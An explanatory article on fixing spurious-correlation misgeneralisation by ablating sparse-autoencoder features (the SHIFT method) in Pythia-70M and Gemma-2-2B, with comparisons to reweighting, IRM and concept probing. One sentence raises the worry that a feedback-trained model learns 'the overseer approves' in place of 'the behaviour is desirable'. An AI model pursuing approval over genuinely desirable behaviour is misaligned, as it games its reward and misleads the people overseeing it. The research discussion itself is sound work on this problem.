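# Correcting misgeneralisation from spurious correlations by ablating sparse-autoencoder features

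## Training data that cannot tell the intended cue from a proxy

A machine-learning classifier uses labelled examples to learn a rule for sorting inputs into categories. Sometimes the property that the developer had in mind and another that happens to accompany it predict the labels equally well. Researchers call the second property's accidental link to the labels a spurious correlation. A model that relies on such a correlation can score perfectly in training and then misgeneralise, meaning it applies the wrong rule to new inputs where the correlation no longer holds.

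Most corrections for this kind of misgeneralisation change the training data or objective. A newer approach uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activations into parts that people can often interpret. Researchers look for the parts that carry the unintended property and delete ("ablate") or constrain them. It is still unclear how far such edits can separate what a developer wanted from something that only looked the same in training.

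### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a developer wants to sort biographies into nurses and professors, and every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. A rule based on profession and a rule based on gender would both label every training example correctly.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built this case from Bias in Bios, a set of roughly 400,000 short biographies annotated for profession and binary gender. They trained on male professors and female nurses only, then tested on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The two rules would score as follows on that test set.

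| Test group (a quarter each) | Profession rule | Gender rule |
|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 100% | 100% |
| Female nurses | 100% | 100% |
| Female professors | 100% | 0% |
| Male nurses | 100% | 0% |
| All four groups | 100% | 50% |

The gender rule has the same 50% accuracy as random guessing, but its errors are systematic. It identifies gender perfectly and misclassifies every female professor and male nurse.

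The *intended cue* is the property of the input that the developer wants the model to use, here profession. The *proxy cue* is an unintended property that also predicts the training labels, here gender. In an *ambiguous training set*, the two cues agree on every example. In a *balanced test set*, they vary independently, which reveals whether a model relies on the proxy. *Disambiguating data* are labelled examples on which the cues disagree. For example, a single male nurse labelled "nurse" contradicts the rule that predicts profession from gender. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy across the combinations of the two cues, which is 100% for a model that follows profession and 0% for one that follows gender.

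High average accuracy can hide reliance on a proxy even when the correlation is imperfect. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. A standard image network averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures but only 60.0% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the label was hair colour and the proxy was gender, the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

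Nor does more test data of the same sort help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the point formally. Let $p$ be the distribution that the training data come from and $L_p(f)$ the expected loss of a rule $f$ on it. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set of near-optimal rules is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Any two rules in this set make nearly the same predictions on inputs from $p$, including held-out inputs. In the biography example, both rules are in the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$, so validating on more male professors and female nurses cannot distinguish them.

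According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), when the training data fit more than one rule, which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. Lee and colleagues add that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to rely on the most salient feature. Neither account includes the developer's intention, except through its effect on the data.

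In a goal-directed agent, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which a system in a new setting keeps the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but behaves consistently with a different goal that also did well in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this to a supervised model's use of unreliable features, since both work on the training distribution but fail outside it while remaining competent.

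### Why the usual remedies need counterexamples

The best-known remedies give rare groups more influence on training. In *reweighting*, the trainer multiplies the loss on each group by a chosen weight, or draws examples from small groups more often. This requires knowing the groups, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes that many real datasets have no group labels. Even with labels, reweighting fails when the training set is ambiguous. The data contain only two of the four groups, male professors and female nurses, and the intended rule and the proxy rule both have zero loss on each. No choice of weights can favour one rule over the other, because there are no female professors or male nurses to weight.

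Training for the worst group runs into the same tie. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. Every training example needs a group label, and a group with no examples cannot enter the maximum. Their smallest groups were tiny but never empty: 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training pictures, and 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces. Those few pictures were the disambiguating data.

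Even with them, Group DRO alone was not enough. A large network can memorise the 56 exceptions, which brings its worst-group training loss near zero and leaves the objective little to correct. On the faces, Group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. It reached 86.7% only with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Ordinary training under a similar penalty reached 37.8%.

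Other methods work without group labels, but they still need the training data to contain exceptions, meaning examples where the proxy gives the wrong answer. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) perturbs the inputs of a fully trained model and selects the training examples whose predictions flip, reasoning that the network fitted the exceptions one by one and so fits them less robustly. Rebalancing with those examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached with true group labels. In an ambiguous training set, where gender always matches the label, a first model that uses gender makes no mistakes, so JTT has no examples to upweight.

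Lee and colleagues tested a case where the intended cue and the proxy were perfectly correlated in training. They joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The vehicle was the intended cue. On test data where digit and vehicle varied independently, ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT did no better than 50%, while their own method, DivDis, exceeded 75%. DivDis trains several output heads on a shared network. Each head must fit the training labels, and the heads' predictions on unlabelled test-like data must stay close to statistically independent. DivDis then uses a few labels to pick a head, and in this experiment a single well-chosen label was enough. Although it needs few labels, DivDis too needs unlabelled inputs in which the cues do not always occur together.

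*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses a different source of information. The trainer divides the data into environments, for example by source, and looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^{e}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^{e}(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

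where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. In practice researchers replace the constraint with a penalty that grows when rescaling the classifier's output would lower the loss in some environment.

The biographies show why this can work. Suppose gender agrees with profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% of the time in another. Leaving other cues aside, the optimal log-odds for gender are ln(99), about 4.6, in the first and ln(4), about 1.4, in the second. A classifier that relies on gender can't be optimal in both, so the penalty discourages using it. The penalty doesn't discourage using profession if profession predicts the label equally well in both environments.

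In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Bias in Bios with those two percentages. They formed ten pairs, each of a mostly male and a mostly female profession, and trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT. Because a biography's vocabulary makes its profession easy to identify, they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor. They reversed the correlation completely in the test set, where every biography described someone of the minority gender in their profession. A classifier that used only gender would score 0% on this set, compared with 50% on a balanced one.

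Ordinary training averaged 43.35% over the ten pairs and IRM averaged 78.78%, with a gain on every pair. The gender cue did more harm when the two professions were similar. The five closest pairs averaged 28.3% with ordinary training and 72.3% with IRM, while the five most distant averaged 58.4% and 85.3%. On attorneys and paralegals, the closest pair, IRM raised the score from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

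These gains are large, but the training data were not strictly ambiguous. One biography in five contradicts the gender rule in the 80% environment, which gives at least 200 counterexamples because each environment held at least 1,000 biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues also used the gender annotations to build the environments, although the IRM objective itself does not need them. In separate experiments with artificial cues, they narrowed the gap between the two environments and found that a small difference was often enough for IRM to start working. With no difference, IRM reduces to ordinary training. This is always the case for a strictly ambiguous set, because gender agrees with the label in every example, however the set is divided. Environments that arise naturally may not differ in the right way either. In one large benchmark that Grunenwald and colleagues review, IRM had no consistent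 advantage over ordinary training.

Developers should often respond by collecting examples of male nurses. Marks and colleagues argue that some tasks don't allow this kind of fix, for instance when the inputs for different classes come from different data sources. They also mention a worry about language models trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the training reward equally well. They further object on principle that a proxy cue is wrong because nobody intended it, however well it predicts.

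If the labels fit both the intended cue and a proxy, the information needed to choose between them has to come from elsewhere, such as a person's knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues took two classifier heads that agreed on a training image and made heat maps of the regions each relied on. The maps showed that one head had used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could choose the correct head from that one image, because classifiers that behave identically on the data can still differ internally.

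### Features, and what it means to interpret one

A heat map says where in an input a model looked, which is of limited use for text, where gender and profession can mingle in a single sentence. The obvious internal units, neurons, are not much better, since one neuron commonly responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better units. Given an activation vector $x$ from some point inside the model, it computes

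$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one that the SAE has learned, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present in the input $x$. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the sum does not reconstruct. A *feature* is one learned direction together with its activation $f_i(x)$; some papers call this a "latent".

Training an SAE balances reconstruction error against a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the $f_i$, which keeps most $f_i$ at or near zero. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small language model, have 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. In the model's main stream of activations, only 54 to 108 features were active on average, depending on the layer. The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Ablating features may therefore fail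 to remove all information about a proxy cue, because some of it can be in the error term, where there is no feature to inspect.

To interpret a feature, an inspector reads the passages where it is most active, checks which output words become more or less likely when it is ablated, and forms a hypothesis about what it tracks. One feature in Pythia-70M is active on female-related words in biographies of women and raises the probability of "husband" and "née", so it presumably represents gender. Another is active on "RN" and "nurse", so it presumably represents profession.

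People's interpretations of SAE features are fallible. Human raters scored randomly chosen SAE features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability, against 32.6 for random neurons. The raters, mostly machine-learning researchers, also tended to name a feature's topic and overlook its grammatical role. In SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues propose, a person interprets the features a classifier uses and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task.

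### Three ways to remove a feature

*Zero ablation* sets the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts $f_i(x)v_i$ from $x$ and leaves the other features and the error term in place. *Mean ablation* sets the activation to its average over some dataset, so the feature no longer varies between inputs but later layers still receive a typical value. *Projection* uses only the direction $v$ and subtracts $(x \cdot v)v$, the entire component of $x$ along $v$, regardless of which features contributed to it.

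Zero ablation, mean ablation and projection can give quite different results, because an SAE with more features than dimensions cannot keep all its directions at right angles. Suppose two features in a plane, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, have activations 2 and 1, with no offset or error, so that $x = (2.6, 0.8)$. Zero ablation of the first feature leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which still has a component of 0.6 along $v_1$. If the feature's average activation is 0.5, mean ablation leaves $(1.1, 0.8)$. Projection leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which has no component along $v_1$, but it also removes part of the second feature. If $v_1$ stood for gender and $v_2$ for nursing, zero ablation could leave some gender information in place, while projection could damage the intended cue.

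The effect of ablation also depends on whether it is applied during or after training. If it is applied afterwards, the model's later layers or classifier have already been trained with the feature present, so accuracy on the intended cue may drop. Some further training with the ablation in place can recover part of it. Ablation during training makes the model fit the labels without the ablated direction. Researchers have tried this against emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The model may learn the intended cue instead, or it may learn another trace of the proxy that the ablation did not cover, and both fit the labels if the training set is ambiguous.

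## Removing gender from a nurse and professor classifier

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) ablates features after training, once the classifier has learned to use the proxy cue. Marks and colleagues tried it on the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, and neither the original classifier nor the corrected one trained on a counterexample. In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, they used two language models, Pythia-70M (about 70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

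The biographies are short and usually contain cues to both gender and profession. In their conference talk, Marks and colleagues gave the examples of a man who "was previously an assistant professor at the University of Arizona" and a woman with "11 years of experience as a nurse practitioner". To turn a language model into a classifier, they ran each biography through it, took the activations at one layer and averaged them over all the tokens (words or parts of words). They then used logistic regression to fit a linear classification head that scores each biography for "nurse" against "professor", without changing the language model.

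The original Pythia classifier was 61.9% accurate for profession on the balanced test set. To measure its reliance on gender, Marks and colleagues scored the same outputs as if "nurse" meant "woman" and "professor" meant "man". Its accuracy for gender was 87.4%. A perfect profession classifier would be 50% accurate for gender, because half of the nurses and half of the professors are women.

These two figures are enough to recover how the classifier did on different kinds of people. Let $a$ be its profession accuracy on the groups where the cues agree (male professors and female nurses) and $d$ its profession accuracy on the groups where they conflict. With four groups of equal size, profession accuracy is $P = (a+d)/2$ and gender accuracy is $G = (a + 1 - d)/2$, so

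$$a = P + G - \tfrac12, \qquad d = P - G + \tfrac12.$$

For Pythia, this gives $a$ = 99.3% and $d$ = 24.5%. The classifier was nearly perfect on the kinds of people it had seen in training, but it misclassified about three-quarters of the female professors and male nurses.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Inspect each one by hand and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
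3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data with the ablations in place.

### Attributing accuracy to features

The first step needs a number for how much a feature matters. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$, and let $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, the usual training loss. The *indirect effect* of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when an experimenter sets that activation to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

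$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x).$$

A positive value means that ablating the feature raises the loss, so the classifier was using it to get the right answer.

Exact indirect effects require a separate run of the model for every feature and every biography. Each of the Gemma SAEs has 16,384 features and each layer has three SAEs, so a single biography would take almost 50,000 runs per layer. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient of $m$, which one backward pass through the model yields for all features at once. It treats the loss as a straight line between the feature's actual value and zero:

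$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = -a \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Researchers call this attribution patching. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the early layers. They therefore used a costlier version based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $N = 10$ evenly spaced points between zero and the actual value:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{(k/N)\,a}.$$

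A made-up classifier with two features shows the difference. Let $g$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let $n$ be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, and let the head compute

$$z = 4g + 2n - 3,$$

with the probability of "nurse" equal to $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A positive $z$ means "nurse". This head labels both training groups correctly, because female nurses get $z = 3$ and male professors get $z = -3$. It is wrong about female professors ($z = 1$) and male nurses ($z = -1$), so it follows gender.

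For a female nurse, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.05. Setting $g$ to zero lowers $z$ to $-1$ and raises the loss to 1.31. Setting $n$ to zero instead lowers $z$ to 1 and raises the loss to 0.31. The exact effects and the two estimates follow.

| | Gender feature | Nursing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indirect effect | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| One gradient (attribution patching) | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Average of ten gradients (integrated gradients) | 1.40 | 0.29 |

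The single gradient is far too small because the classifier is already confident. At $z = 3$ the loss curve is nearly flat, so its slope there is a poor guide to the steep part that the ablation would cross. The average of ten gradients taken along the whole path is within about 11% of the exact value for both features.

The gender feature correctly gets the highest score in this example, since attribution measures what the classifier uses. On an ambiguous training set, features that carry the proxy and features that carry the intended cue both lower the loss, so ranking features by their effect on that loss cannot separate them. SHIFT relies on a person to tell them apart.

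Marks and colleagues summed each feature's effect over the tokens of a biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the features whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, few enough for a person to inspect. The researchers also treated the SAE error terms as parts of the model and scored them in the same way.

### Judging and ablating the features

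Marks and colleagues looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. They judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 irrelevant to the task. Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names. The relevant ones included the "RN" and "nurse" feature described earlier and one active on passages about science and academia.

The example passages they read there came from a large general text corpus, so this step used extra unlabelled text but no extra labels or biographies. A later section covers whether a person's judgement amounts to hidden data. The features in this circuit were also easier to interpret than most. Human raters gave the 30 with the largest effects an average of 81.5 out of 100, well above the score for randomly chosen SAE features.

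The third step is zero ablation of the irrelevant features. At this point the classification head still has its old weights.

In the fourth step, Marks and colleagues fitted a new head to the ablated model's activations. They used the same data on male professors and female nurses as before, and again kept the language model frozen.

Marks and colleagues could not interpret some of Gemma's features. These features were active mainly on the marker that opens every input, and ablating them could change the output a lot, but the words they promoted did not reveal their role. Marks and colleagues left them in place, along with the SAE error terms, so SHIFT removes only what a person can recognise as irrelevant.

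### What the ablations achieved

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, in per cent. Profession accuracy and worst-group accuracy should be high, and gender accuracy should be close to 50.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
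| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
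| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with correct profession labels, which a developer could build given plenty of examples of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's average accuracy on both models. Its accuracy on the worst group was within 0.2 points of the oracle's on Gemma and 2.9 points on Pythia.

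The original Gemma classifier's accuracy was unusually low because of the layer Marks and colleagues chose to supply its input activations. For Pythia, they chose the second-to-last layer based on accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that data, so they used the balanced set for this one choice, which they disclosed. They picked layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. The gain from 67.7% to 95.0% is therefore probably larger than it would have been at a typical layer, although the final 95.0% still equals the oracle's score at layer 22.

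Ablating 55 randomly chosen SAE features did almost nothing, which shows that not just any 55 ablations would help. This is a weak control, though, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Ablating a random 55 of the 67 features that the Pythia classifier used would have been a stronger control.

The feature skyline tests the human judgements more directly. A skyline is a comparison that uses information the method does not have. Marks and colleagues used the gender labels of the balanced set, rather than reading the features, to find the 55 or 43 features in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy, and ablated those. On Pythia, SHIFT without retraining matched the skyline's profession accuracy and had higher worst-group accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%). On Gemma, its profession accuracy was 4.8 points lower than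 the skyline's and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7 points lower.

The comparison supports the conclusion that people who read the features chose about as well as the skyline, an automatic procedure that had the gender labels. Marks and colleagues go further and conclude that SHIFT picks the best features to remove, or close to it, but the skyline is not an upper limit, since SHIFT can beat it by 13 points. The skyline selects features for their effect on gender accuracy, and some of those may also carry information about profession.

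### Why ablation alone damaged Gemma

For Pythia, ablation provided most of the improvement and retraining added a little. For Gemma, profession accuracy after ablation alone was only 76.0% overall and 50.0% for the worst group. Remaining gender bias doesn't explain this, because gender accuracy had already dropped to 51.5%.

The formulas for $a$ and $d$ show where the errors were. Gemma's classifier was right about 99.6% of male professors and female nurses before the ablation but only 77.5% afterwards, so the ablation also damaged the easy cases, where the two cues agree.

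The made-up classifier $z = 4g + 2n - 3$ shows one way this can happen. Ablating the gender feature sets $g$ to 0 for everyone. Both groups of nurses then get $z = -1$ and both groups of professors get $z = -3$, so the head labels everybody a professor. It no longer uses gender, and it still scores nurses 2 points higher than professors, but the threshold of 3 was right only when the gender feature added 4 points to half the training examples. A new head, such as $z = 4n - 2$, sorts all four groups correctly from the same activations.

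Gemma's scores fit this account. Accuracy averaged 74.5% over the two groups where the cues conflict, and the worst group was at 50.0%. The worst group must have been one of these two, because if it were a group where the cues agree, the other such group would need an accuracy above 100%. The other conflicting group was therefore close to 99%. Error rates of about 50% and 1% in these two groups, with almost no remaining use of gender, are what one would expect if the head now favoured one profession.

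Retraining gives stronger evidence, because it changed only the linear head and still raised profession accuracy to 95.0%. The activations after ablation must therefore have contained nearly all the profession information that a linear head could use, but the original head was no longer well fitted to them.

### Why retraining did not bring the bias back

The fourth step works even though the retraining data are the same male professors and female nurses that produced the biased classifier, and a rule based on gender still fits them perfectly. Gender accuracy after retraining was 52.0% for Pythia and 52.4% for Gemma.

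This is partly because the language model was frozen. Retraining the head could not switch an ablated feature back on or build a new representation of gender in the earlier layers, so the new head could use only the directions left in the ablated activations. Full fine-tuning after the ablation would have given the model more ways to recover the proxy.

The other part is that a linear head, when two cues fit the labels equally well, puts more weight on the one that varies more strongly. Suppose that two cues always agree in training and that one is twice as large as the other. If plain gradient descent starts from zero weights, each weight grows in proportion to the size of its cue. A cue's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, so the larger cue contributes four times as much, and it decides the answer whenever the two conflict. If gender starts out as the larger cue, the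 head learns to follow gender. If the ablation then shrinks gender to half the size of profession, the same training on the same data produces a head in which profession contributes four times as much. (This is only a sketch. Marks and colleagues used a different optimiser, AdamW, and real activations have many correlated directions.)

If this explanation is right, SHIFT only has to make gender weaker than profession in the activations that reach the head, not remove every trace of it. The table measures how much the classifier uses gender, and a classifier can ignore information that is still present. A proxy with many strong traces would be harder to remove, because if a person missed a few of them, the new head could easily learn the old rule.

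Retraining could have failed in this way, and the experiment tested whether it would. The ablations removed enough gender information that, after retraining on the ambiguous data, the classifier relied more on profession than on gender.

### Why neurons did not work as well

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons instead of SAE features. They gave up at the second step because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly in sentences that contained capital letters or numbers. Another activated positively on words that began with a capital and negatively on many other words with no obvious theme. Neither pattern shows whether the neuron is more related to gender or to profession. Raters gave the 30 neurons with the largest effects in this task an average interpretability score of 36.0 out of 100, less than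 half the score of the corresponding features.

The neuron skyline used the balanced set, rather than interpretation, to find the 55 or 43 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy, and fixed each at its mean. Pythia's profession accuracy rose to 75.5%, well below the 88.5% from SHIFT without retraining. Gemma's fell slightly, and its worst-group accuracy dropped from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most useful for predicting gender also helped predict profession, so removing them hurt both.

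However, removing equal numbers of neurons and features may not be a fair comparison. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues found that 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma, the figures were 500 and about 50,000. If gender is spread over neurons in a similar way, 43 neurons are a much smaller part of what Gemma uses to represent it than 43 features are, and the neuron skyline may have failed partly because it removed too little.

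The choice of neurons also matters. In this experiment, a neuron was one coordinate of a model component's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used values from one step earlier in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The MLP computes a long list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each separately, and then mixes them into its output. Because the function acts on each value separately, individual values are more likely to be meaningful before they are mixed. On the same grammar tasks, with the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of these values were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With a better attribution method as well, a circuit of about 200 values reproduced almost all of the model's performance, making it as small as circuits made of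 SAE features.

SHIFT needs a small circuit, but someone must also be able to recognise what each unit does and remove it without removing other things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse approximations of an MLP layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of the transcoder features. Over the whole range of activations, the neurons were noticeably less interpretable, because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things at lower strengths.

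An inspector who reads only the examples that activate such a neuron most strongly might therefore label it "female names" and ablate it. That would also remove its weaker responses to other things, perhaps including hospitals. Marks and colleagues' neuron result still holds for the neurons they used. It is an open question whether SHIFT would work on neurons inside the MLP if more of them were ablated or only their strong activations were removed.

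### Naming the intended cue instead

Whereas SHIFT removes the features a person identifies as irrelevant, in concept bottleneck probing (CBP) a person lists the relevant concepts and the classifier uses only those. Marks and colleagues adapted CBP from a method for classifying medical images.

They chose 20 keywords, ten to do with nursing, such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication", and ten to do with academia, such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "grant". For each keyword they took the model's activation on its last token and subtracted the average over all 20, which gave a concept vector $c_i$. Without the subtraction, the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. They then replaced the activation $x$ of each biography with 20 numbers, its cosine similarities to the concept vectors:

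$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 20.$$

Finally, they trained a linear classifier on these 20 numbers, again with male professors and female nurses only.

CBP needs no SAE and no inspection of features. On Gemma, its accuracy was 90.2% for profession and 86.7% for the worst group, far above the 76.0% and 50.0% that SHIFT reached without retraining. CBP's gender accuracy was 50.1%, about as close to the ideal as any method came.

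Gender accuracy on Gemma was near 50% with both methods, so CBP's lead over SHIFT without retraining doesn't mean that the SAE ablations left more gender information than the keywords did. CBP trains its classifier on the restricted inputs, while SHIFT without retraining applies an old classifier head to activations it was never fitted to. SHIFT after retraining is the fairer comparison, and it beat CBP on Gemma by 4.8 points on profession and 6.2 on the worst group. On Pythia it beat CBP by 9.8 and 21.3 points, and SHIFT was ahead there even without retraining.

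CBP is still a strong alternative. On Gemma, it used a list of 20 words to close most of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle. Both methods rely on a person knowing that the task is about professions, but CBP gets that knowledge into the classifier with much less work.

CBP has different weaknesses from SHIFT. It discards anything the keyword list does not cover, which may be why it fell short of the oracle. A keyword's activation can also encode the proxy. If a model's activation for "nurse" points partly towards women, a biography of a woman will be more similar to it whatever her job. This could explain why gender accuracy on Pythia stayed at 60.1%, although Marks and colleagues did not isolate the cause. CBP also requires a developer to know the intended cue well enough to describe it in words, whereas SHIFT can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of.

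### Limits of the experiment

Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT has the advantage of working even when the unintended signals aren't known ahead of time. The experiment is a weak test of this claim because they built the ambiguous set around gender and then judged the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of pronouns and first names. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well.

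The first limitation they list is SHIFT's reliance on SAEs. It needs one for every part of the model it covers, and training them takes a lot of computation, though only once per model. They used existing SAEs for Gemma but had to train their own for Pythia. Anything the SAEs fail to capture stays uninterpretable after SHIFT.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative. The classifier scores are quantitative, but they depend on 113 judgements about what a feature means and whether it matters. They note that labels may vary between annotators and with the task. For example, a feature for midwifery would carry information about both nursing and gender, and two careful people could disagree about whether to remove it.

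## Whether deleting gendered words does as well

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on gender can delete words such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier on what is left, which takes much less work than SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this gives about the same accuracy as SHIFT. The post argues that the biography task is too easy to validate SHIFT or anything like it, but does not call SHIFT itself a bad method.

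### Ten features that respond to single words

Before a language model's first layer, an embedding table turns each token into a vector. Pythia-70M gives "she" the same vector in every biography, because no layer has yet looked at the surrounding words. If $e(w)$ is the vector for token $w$, an SAE feature at this point has the activation $f_i(e(w))$, which depends on the token and nothing else. Ablating a set $S$ of these features therefore makes a fixed change to each token's vector:

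$$e(w) \;\longrightarrow\; e(w) - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(e(w))\, v_i.$$

In effect, the ablation hands the model an edited dictionary in which "she" and "he" are harder to tell apart.

Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia were embedding features. The post gives results for ablating only those ten, and for ablating only the other 45, without retraining the classification head. The table compares these results with the original figures and the word-deletion results discussed below. It shows percentage accuracy at classifying profession on the balanced test set.

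| Change to Pythia-70M or its data | Layer the classifier reads | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding features ablated | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 later features ablated | 4 | about 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 ablated | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| All 55 ablated, head retrained | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | not given |

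Ablating the ten embedding features alone produced 89% of the accuracy gain from ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 alone produced about 83%, so SHIFT can get most of its gain without the embedding features. The two sets overlap heavily in what they remove. A gender feature in a later layer gets much of its input from words like "she", so an experimenter can remove the same signal at the embedding or in a later layer. The sets differ more on the worst group, where the embedding features alone produced 93% of the improvement and the later ones alone produced 66%.

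The post's ablations replicate those in an appendix to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The paper's Pythia classifier started at 59%. It reached 86% with ablations at the embedding only, 84% at layers 0 to 4 only, and 88% with both.

The same appendix has a result that favours SHIFT. Using TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% by ablating features at layer 4 alone. SHIFT evidently doesn't need the embedding features, but it may still do no more than edit words, because activations in later layers still carry information about their own token. A feature at layer 4 may respond either to a subtle impression of the person's gender or just to the word "she".

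### Deleting the words

For the more direct test, the post's deletion list covered pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics. In a sample biography of a nurse manager, deletion removes every "she" and "her" but leaves the name Alison and the fact that she is a mother of two. The other sample, about an electrical engineer, refers to him only as "Dr. Bigelow", "he" and "his", so deletion leaves hardly anything that indicates his gender.

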